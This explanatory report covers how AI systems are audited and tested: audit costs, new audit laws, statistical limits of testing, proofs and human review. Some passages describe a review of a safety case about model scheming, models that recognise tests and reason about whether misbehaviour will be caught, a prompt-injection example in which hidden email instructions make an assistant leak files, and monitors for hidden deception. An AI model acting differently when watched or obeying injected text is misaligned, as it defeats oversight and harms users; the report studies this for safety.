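The higher levels are meant to cover the company as a whole, because an audit can be right about one product and still miss the main danger. For example, a developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. An audit's conclusions also go out of date when the company changes a system's configuration, so the higher levels include continuous monitoring.

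Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their prices are loose guesses, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies. Brundage heads one of these, AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for audits, and its budget allows a rough check of the prices. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year with overheads. At that rate, the price of a level 1 audit would cover between 8 and 16 months of one person's work, which seems believable for a small team working for a few weeks or months.

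*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports how much labour one review took. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six people examined it for about a day a week over three months. This came to four person-months, which would cost about $155,000 at AVERI's budget per head.

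DeepMind argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that the model did not have both.

Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents to challenge the first step. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 bad trading code cost Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In both cases someone was able to change an important system without stealth, and the ordinary safeguards failed. This is a good objection to DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. It is less conclusive about scheming, because a model that intended harm might have to hide its intention before anyone let it make the change.

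Barrett and colleagues found that the test results only weakly supported the second step as a claim about real use. They also couldn't tell what DeepMind counted as "severe" harm, whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the company had relied on the case when it decided to release the model. The last uncertainty affects how much weight their criticisms deserve, because they applied the standard for a deployment decision to a document that may only have been research. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests.

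Much of the team's work was filling in what DeepMind had not supplied, such as a list of ways the model could cause harm. The team had little contact with the company. Barrett and colleagues write that with more contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. Limited access therefore made the review take more work and left its findings less certain.

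Reviewers who do work with a company may still see very little. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, assesses one section of Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They ran no tests of their own, so the review would fall short of level 1. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also taken part in a broader pilot, which produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks from agents that AI companies use internally.

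### What Illinois and the White House accord require

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of AI developers, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York have similar laws on safety plans and incident reports but require no audit.

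The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, all of which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty and the transparency reports start on 1 January 2028. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency will enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results.

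Illinois checks whether companies keep their own promises, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, calls this "a fairly light touch". A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough, but it is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

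The White House has set an earlier date, but it is not legally binding. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the administration in September 2026 and have now agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before anyone has examined a model.

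### Whether enough auditors exist

Six companies looking for auditors in the same month would strain a field this small. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI thinks a concerted effort can overcome the shortage.

The number of people needed may not be large. If the Massachusetts bill covered the six companies in the accord, it would require six compliance audits and about 18 risk evaluations a year. At Brundage's prices and AVERI's budget per head, those 24 jobs would need 16 to 31 full-time people at level 1, and more than 50 at level 2. Financial auditing employs far more. But the people doing this work need to understand how the models work, how companies make decisions, and subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people.

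Auditors also have to be independent, and others have to believe they are. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Strict rules on independence would shrink the pool of auditors further, at least at first, because much of the expertise comes from people who have worked for or with the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also want some legal protection for auditors, who might otherwise refuse the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit they could not afford.

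An accountant can check a company's books against settled accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of whether humans could lose control of AI has nothing comparable. Companies do not make standardised claims about that risk that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. If she is right, more auditors will not by themselves make the tests adequate. Auditors can still establish whether a company kept its own promises, such as running particular tests, and an audit like the one in Illinois requires only that.

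### What EU conformity assessment costs

For most of the high-risk uses named in the EU's AI Act, such as hiring, the provider assesses its own system. It prepares technical documentation, checks the system against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A certification body (a "notified body" in EU law) takes part mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need one.

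The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures, responsibilities and records that governs how the company designs, tests and monitors its products. Including this system in a cost estimate changes the total more than any other factor.

Most published estimates go back to two documents from 2021: the European Commission's impact assessment for the draft AI Act, and a supporting study by the think tank CEPS with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Both use the example of an AI system worth about €170,000.

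| Item | Estimate in 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Meeting all the requirements for one system (supporting study) | about €29,300 |
| Meeting the requirements for one system, provider's share (Commission) | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Human oversight by the organisation using the system (Commission) | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |
| Verifying that one system complies (Commission) | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Setting up a quality management system from nothing (supporting study) | €193,000 to €330,000 |
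| Maintaining the quality management system (supporting study) | about €71,400 a year |

The study's figure of €29,300 is 17% of the system's price and applies to a company that does not already do any of the required work. The Commission's figure for providers is much lower, apparently because it leaves out work that a careful company would do anyway. The Commission also counts human oversight separately, as a cost to the user.

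The Center for Data Innovation warned in 2021 that a small company with one high-risk system could pay far more, up to €400,000. The think tank is critical of the Act, and its parent organisation takes money from technology companies. Setting up a quality management system at the study's highest price and running it for a year costs €401,400, so this item alone can account for the whole sum. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already have such a system and would only need to adapt it. A manufacturer of medical devices generally has one because other laws require it, so €400,000 could be far too high an estimate for that company. The estimate could be about right for a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants and may have no such system.

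The think tank also put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Such a total depends heavily on how much AI the high-risk rules cover, which the Commission estimated at 5% to 15% of all AI applications. Applying the 17% to AI outside those rules would inflate it many times over.

All these figures are forecasts for a draft that legislators later changed. Nobody has measured the real cost, because no provider has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). It postponed the rules to December 2027 or, for AI inside regulated products, August 2028.

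The Commission claimed that its wider Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That sum also covers changes to rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so it can't be compared with the cost of the AI Act alone. Delay saves less than it appears to, because a company that must have a quality management system in December 2027 still has to pay for it. But the company gains time to wait for technical standards, and may avoid building something it would have to redo.

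### Who can afford it

The largest developers can easily pay for these checks. An audit costing $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that only just meets the Illinois threshold. A set of agent tests costing tens of thousands of dollars is also small compared with the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face cites as the cost of training a leading language model. The main drawbacks for these developers are probably that a review could delay a release and that confidential information could leak.

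Small companies pay more relative to their size because much of the cost is fixed. A company with 20 high-risk AI systems would pay between €10,000 and €17,000 per AI system to set up a quality management system, while a company with a single €170,000 AI system would pay more than that system is worth. The Act lets the smallest firms meet some of the quality-management requirements in a simplified way, which should help, but they still have to do the testing and the paperwork.

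Academics can afford to run some evaluations, but often not enough times to trust the result. Comparing six agents on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Hugging Face warns that if only the leading companies can pay for reliable tests, outsiders will have to depend on the companies' own numbers. The cheapest remedy it proposes is to share the full records of each run. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may now each pay for much the same test because whoever ran it earlier published only a final score.

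Non-profit evaluators rely heavily on donors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in the following year. US states have small budgets, and government salaries make it hard for public regulators to compete with AI companies for staff. According to Irwin, most advocates of independent audits in the United States assume that the government would be too slow to do the work itself. Two members of Congress are nevertheless drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there are enough private auditors.

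Illinois avoids most of the expense by making developers hire their own auditors. This suits a state with little money, but the auditor then depends on future work from the company it is judging. Financial auditing has the same arrangement, but a public board inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They would let companies pay for audits at levels 1 and 2 if the financial ties are disclosed. From level 3 upwards, they would require another source of money, which would have to cover several million dollars a year for each developer.

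## Why passing tests cannot show zero risk

An organisation can run only a finite number of tests, however much it spends. If a system passes them all, its failure rate may be zero or too low for that many tests to reveal. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose each use of a system fails with the same probability p, independently of all the others. A single test then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run has only a 5% chance, set

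(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

When a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If the public uses the system ten million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 failures a day.

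The real number may be much lower, but the tests can't establish that. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. At 10 million uses a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, which equals the number of runs in three days of real use. At just under $2 a run, the average for agents on the leaderboard described earlier, the tests would cost about $55 million. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then fixed the fault, they would change the system slightly and might introduce a new fault.

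### Aircraft and cars

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure with one computer, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 at once.

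A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less strict than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the software, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

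t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before the odds of another billion were even.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, from 289 units of running time to 1,054. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

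The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and involve about 96 deaths.

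Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the same comparison. Testing can therefore establish much about frequent harms but least about rare ones, which are often the worst. A larger fleet could finish sooner, with three thousand cars covering 275 million miles in five months, but by then the cars would effectively be in service, and other road users would be bearing the risk.

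Butler and Finelli showed that even extreme reliability becomes testable if a system receives inputs slowly in service and testers can run them quickly. At one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and the budget.

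Cheap tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the grader is reliable. If a grader notices only a third of an AI system's failures, n tests with no detected failures leave an upper bound on the failure rate of 9/n instead of 3/n. With 10,000 tests, that allows up to 9,000 failures a day in the earlier example.

### Adding evidence from outside the tests

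Kalra and Paddock's result holds for assessors whose only evidence is miles driven without an accident. In a mailing-list message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defended the result for that case and added that it also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Assessors usually have other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system and what they have already verified.

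*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a stated degree of belief and updates it on the test results. Assessors can rarely justify a complete set of prior beliefs, so the method requires only one statement from them, such as "we are 90% confident that this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". The calculation then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. The table shows how many miles without a death assessors need to be 95% confident that the car is no worse than a human driver.

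| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| None used (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

These figures follow from the odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the 95% target means 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. In the worst case, a car that misses its goal is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, which makes it hard to detect. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−pn), where p is the human death rate per mile. A car that meets the goal is much safer and will almost certainly drive that far without a death. A test with no deaths therefore multiplies the odds by about e^(pn), which reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles. Starting from 10% confidence, the odds have to grow 171-fold.

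This is a sound way to reduce testing if there is evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A good track record gives much weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a development method will succeed again as (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, or about 8%. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new AI model with abilities that its predecessors lacked.

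Under this method, a death greatly increases the mileage needed to support a safety claim. After one death, assessors who started with 90% confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, compared with 243 million in the classical calculation. No amount of driving without a death could convince them that the car was safer than its design goal, because they never stated a belief about anything safer.

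A cautious release can also provide some of the missing evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of a release to a conservative prediction of how long the system will run without failure. Few people are exposed at the start, when confidence is lowest, but they still bear a risk that the tests could not exclude.

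Bridge engineers can also gain confidence by loading a bridge well beyond the traffic it will carry. If it holds, it will almost certainly hold under less. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to the strength of a structure varying smoothly with an identifiable stress. Software has no equivalent of weight, so a program that has handled difficult inputs can still fail on an odd combination of ordinary ones. Red-teaming an AI model has the same limitation. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

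### Forecasting rare behaviour

Unlike a crash record, an AI model lets testers repeat the same query many times and measure how likely it is to produce a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood the query's elicitation probability. If a model refuses a dangerous request 199 times out of 200, the elicitation probability is 0.5%, even though a single trial would almost certainly look safe.

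From a few hundred such probabilities, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the extreme scores follow a common statistical pattern, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

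The forecasts were tested against sets of up to 90,000 queries about making dangerous substances. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes, forecasts of the worst query underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, but their average error was still about fiftyfold (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The forecasts are useful for finding a danger before it appears, but too imprecise to certify that a danger is absent.

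*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the risk of a harmful answer to a given query with fewer samples. The researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this altered version and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples with no harmful answers would only support an upper bound of one in 167, and a bound of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such samples. The method estimates risk for one query at a time, so testers still have to know which queries matter.

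OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that came closer to real use. Researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They counted how often the new replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered their predictions before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. For earlier models, they made the comparison in retrospect.

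The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The method would also have found the one new kind of misbehaviour the researchers identified in this period, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

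These are good results for ordinary misbehaviour, and the comparison with real traffic makes them more convincing than a laboratory score. But OpenAI states that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 50 times a day. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method, divides the remaining problem into simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to notice what is wrong in them, and more computing helps only with the first.

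Outside auditors can use a weaker version. When OpenAI used public conversations instead of its own recent data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This version still seems accurate enough to catch a company that badly understates a common problem.

### When the test does not match the use

All these calculations depend on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a translation system passes 10,000 tests on typed letters, but 1% of the letters it receives in service are handwritten. It could fail on every handwritten letter. At ten million letters a day, that would be 100,000 daily failures, more than 30 times the upper bound given by the rule of three.

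The tests also have to be independent. If testers produce 10,000 questions by rewording 100 originals, and whether the system succeeds depends only on the original question, they have effectively run only 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

Past conversations are a better sample than invented questions, but future use may differ from them. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users take a more capable model into new settings. In OpenAI's simulations, the largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment, such as web searches that no longer returned the same results, and less from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't stop users from changing what they ask.

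#### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the configuration tested, which is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, filters and settings. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests of self-driving cars support a claim about reliability only if they were run on the same version of the software. AI services change often, and either the developer or the deployer can make the change. At the rate of public use in the earlier example, 30 million clean tests take three days, so a developer who updated a model every day would have to run them faster to finish them on one version.

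*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises existing practice for tending either to discard all the earlier evidence after a small change, which is wasteful, or to keep all of it, which is reckless. It proposes giving the old evidence partial weight. An earlier calculation by Zhao and colleagues indicates how much more testing a little doubt can require. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to pass. If assessors are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. That is far more than the old version needed, because the old version was supported by strong evidence about its design and the new one is supported only by a fairly weak belief that it is no worse.

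Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the audit levels described earlier, warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an audit's findings misleading "within days or weeks". They call gradual change in the settings "configuration drift". They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they no longer apply. Slow-moving matters such as a company's governance would get periodic reviews, a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would cover the rest.

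#### Parts that are safe separately

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that someone reaches by examining a part as if it were the whole. For example, an auditor who tests a model without its tools can report accurate results and still be wrong about the overall risk.

An assistant that summarises incoming email and a separate tool that sends email may each be harmless alone. If someone connects them, a stranger can email the assistant hidden instructions, and it may follow them and send private files to the stranger. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, say such attacks work because many AI systems do not reliably distinguish material to read from orders to obey. They also point out that a system can pass tests of single exchanges but fail over a long conversation in which a user approaches a harmful request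 through steps that each look innocent. If the system has a memory, something it stored in one session can affect later ones.

Combining two safeguards can also give less protection than their separate scores suggest. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful outputs. If their misses were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. But if 2% of harmful outputs are hard to recognise, and each filter independently misses half of those and none of the rest, each still misses 1% overall, while both miss one in 200, fifty times as many. Littlewood and Strigini reported this pattern in software written by separate teams. Running several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures were independent, partly because the teams found the same inputs difficult.

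#### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, as American regulators revealed in 2015. Some AI models can detect that they are probably being tested, and this can affect their behaviour. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. The figure was almost 100% for conventional tests, which consist mostly of invented examples.

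Whether a model recognises a test matters when the test is meant to show if the model will follow rules or avoid deception. Recognition does no harm in itself, and it probably makes little difference to a test of arithmetic. OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason about what an evaluator wants to see and, when misbehaving, about whether anyone will catch them. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude from experiments by several groups that good behaviour under one form of oversight may not carry over to another, though they add that this does not make deployed models inherently deceptive.

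If a model behaves better in tests, a clean record bounds its failure rate only in tests. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower that bound but would not tell us more about real use. Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem, as OpenAI's figures show. For agents, OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original files and records of earlier tool use, an automated judge could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones. However, the researchers detect some kinds of misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, so the method would work less well if future models left out important steps or learned to hide their intentions.

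### What proof can establish

Tests can only sample a system's behavior, whereas a proof of safety would cover every case. A theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out one way of getting such a proof. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never prints the word FIRE", rather than how its code is written. Unless every program has the property or none does, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

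No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will print FIRE. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program will ever finish running, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. Given a program P, we can build another, Q, that runs P with its output suppressed and then prints FIRE. Q prints FIRE if and only if P finishes, so checking Q would reveal whether P finishes.

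Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works on all programs, but engineers can still choose to write the kind of program that they know how to verify. A checker can also return "unknown" in hard cases, as many useful ones do. The theorem does not apply directly to a model whose input and output are limited in length, because someone could in principle try every input. This is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that can write and run its own programs comes closer to the general case that the theorem covers.

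#### Machine-checked mathematics

When people can state exactly what must be true, checking can now be extremely strong. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At one line a second, a person would need more than six months to read it without a break.

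Nobody has to read a Lean proof line by line, because Lean accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This holds even if the author is careless, dishonest or an AI model. People still need to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they have in mind and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, but that is a far smaller job. By contrast, a lawyer reviewing the legal memo discussed earlier has to check every part that could be wrong.

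Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs about software. The proof may contain a mistake, and the formal description it applies to may not match the real product and its surroundings. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the first problem, and Lean has done so, but the second problem remains.

No one has an adequate formal description of "causes no harm". Whether an answer about drug doses causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which are both outside the system. People also disagree about what counts as harm and how much of it is tolerable. Even a modest requirement can be hard to state. No one has a formula for which CT images show bleeding in the brain, which is why hospitals use a trained model for the task. Researchers can prove narrower claims about neural networks, for instance that no tiny change to the pixels of a particular image would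 alter the result, but the result may still be wrong.

Proof is more useful for the software around a model. Engineers can state and prove that a payment program never releases a payment above €1,000 without a human's approval, whatever the AI agent requests. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend this separation, in which the model proposes actions and something outside it authorises them. A proof about such a safeguard could also supply the prior confidence required for Zhao's calculation. It would still protect only against what the rule covers. An agent could make 50 payments of €900 without approval unless whoever wrote the rule had anticipated this.

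#### What proof costs

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of code do what its specification says. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line of kernel code, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel. Nearly half the effort went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would need about six person-years of proof. For the proof, they assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

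AI is reducing the work of writing mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then.

Software verification uses the same kind of proof checker, so the cost of proving things about programs has very probably fallen too. It is harder to judge by how much, because an AI system can use a great deal of computing to find a proof, and software changes in ways that a theorem does not. Writing the specification is still not easy. An AI model can draft one, but a person has to decide whether it expresses what the organisation wants, and a flawless proof of the wrong specification could give false confidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011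 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false in practice. Such records would help more than another estimate of how many bugs proof ought to prevent.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. If it worked well enough, it could provide evidence that tests can't provide, such as evidence that a model was treating a situation as a test or pursuing an aim that had not yet affected its answers. Explaining a large language model this way means making sense of billions of numbers set by training rather than written by engineers.

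Researchers have managed this only in part. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, though newer tools may do better.

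A partial view of a model's workings is useful as an additional alarm and as a guide to where testers should look, but it does not support a claim that a model is safe because a monitor found nothing. The monitor must itself be tested, and the rule of three applies to those tests too. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of cases of hidden deception, researchers would need to run it on 300 genuine cases without a miss. If genuine cases are rare, they will have to deliberately train models to deceive, and the monitor may then have learned to recognise only the artificial kind.

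## Why human and automated reviewers miss errors

Tests miss some failures, so organisations also rely on people to notice errors while the system is in use. In the experiments described below, people stopped as many as 92% of the errors they faced in one situation and about 5% in another.

### How a review fails

Suppose an insurance clerk approves payouts that an AI system proposes, and one proposal in 200 is wrong. At 100 proposals a day, the clerk receives a wrong one about every two days. To stop it, the clerk must be paying attention when it arrives and check it against something other than the system's explanation. The clerk also needs enough time to check and the power to refuse.

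People get worse at spotting anomalies when they passively watch something that nearly always works, an effect called vigilance decrement. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The autothrottle malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments. When the autopilot disengaged, they failed to recover control.

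The proposal also influences the clerk before any checking starts. If it suggests a payout of €4,200 and gives tidy reasons, the clerk adjusts from that figure instead of working one out independently, which psychologists call anchoring. Each correct proposal gives the clerk a little more reason to trust the next one. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for reliance that grows faster than the evidence for it, because severe failures are too rare to correct it.

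Reviewers can run out of time even when they use no AI. When a debtor never responds to a lawsuit, an American court can issue a default judgment ordering them to pay, provided the creditor's papers meet certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 100 such judgments from a Californian court. Of these, 37 contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first, four should have been for less money, and four should not have been granted. The files average about 55 pages. The researchers' assistants spent 14 minutes on each, while court staff may have only four.

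Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with advice from an AI tool. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments. This rate was the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further off under time pressure.

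After reviewing hundreds of harmless requests, people can start clicking "approve" out of habit, which is known as approval fatigue. This may account for some of the silent approvals at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

Even an attentive clerk may lack the evidence to object. If the screen shows only the system's summary of a claim, careful reading won't reveal that it omits a letter from the claimant. Invented sources can be just as hard to spot. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. Even a clerk who finds an error may need a manager's consent to stop the payment.

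### Automation bias in medicine and law

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, in which people accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

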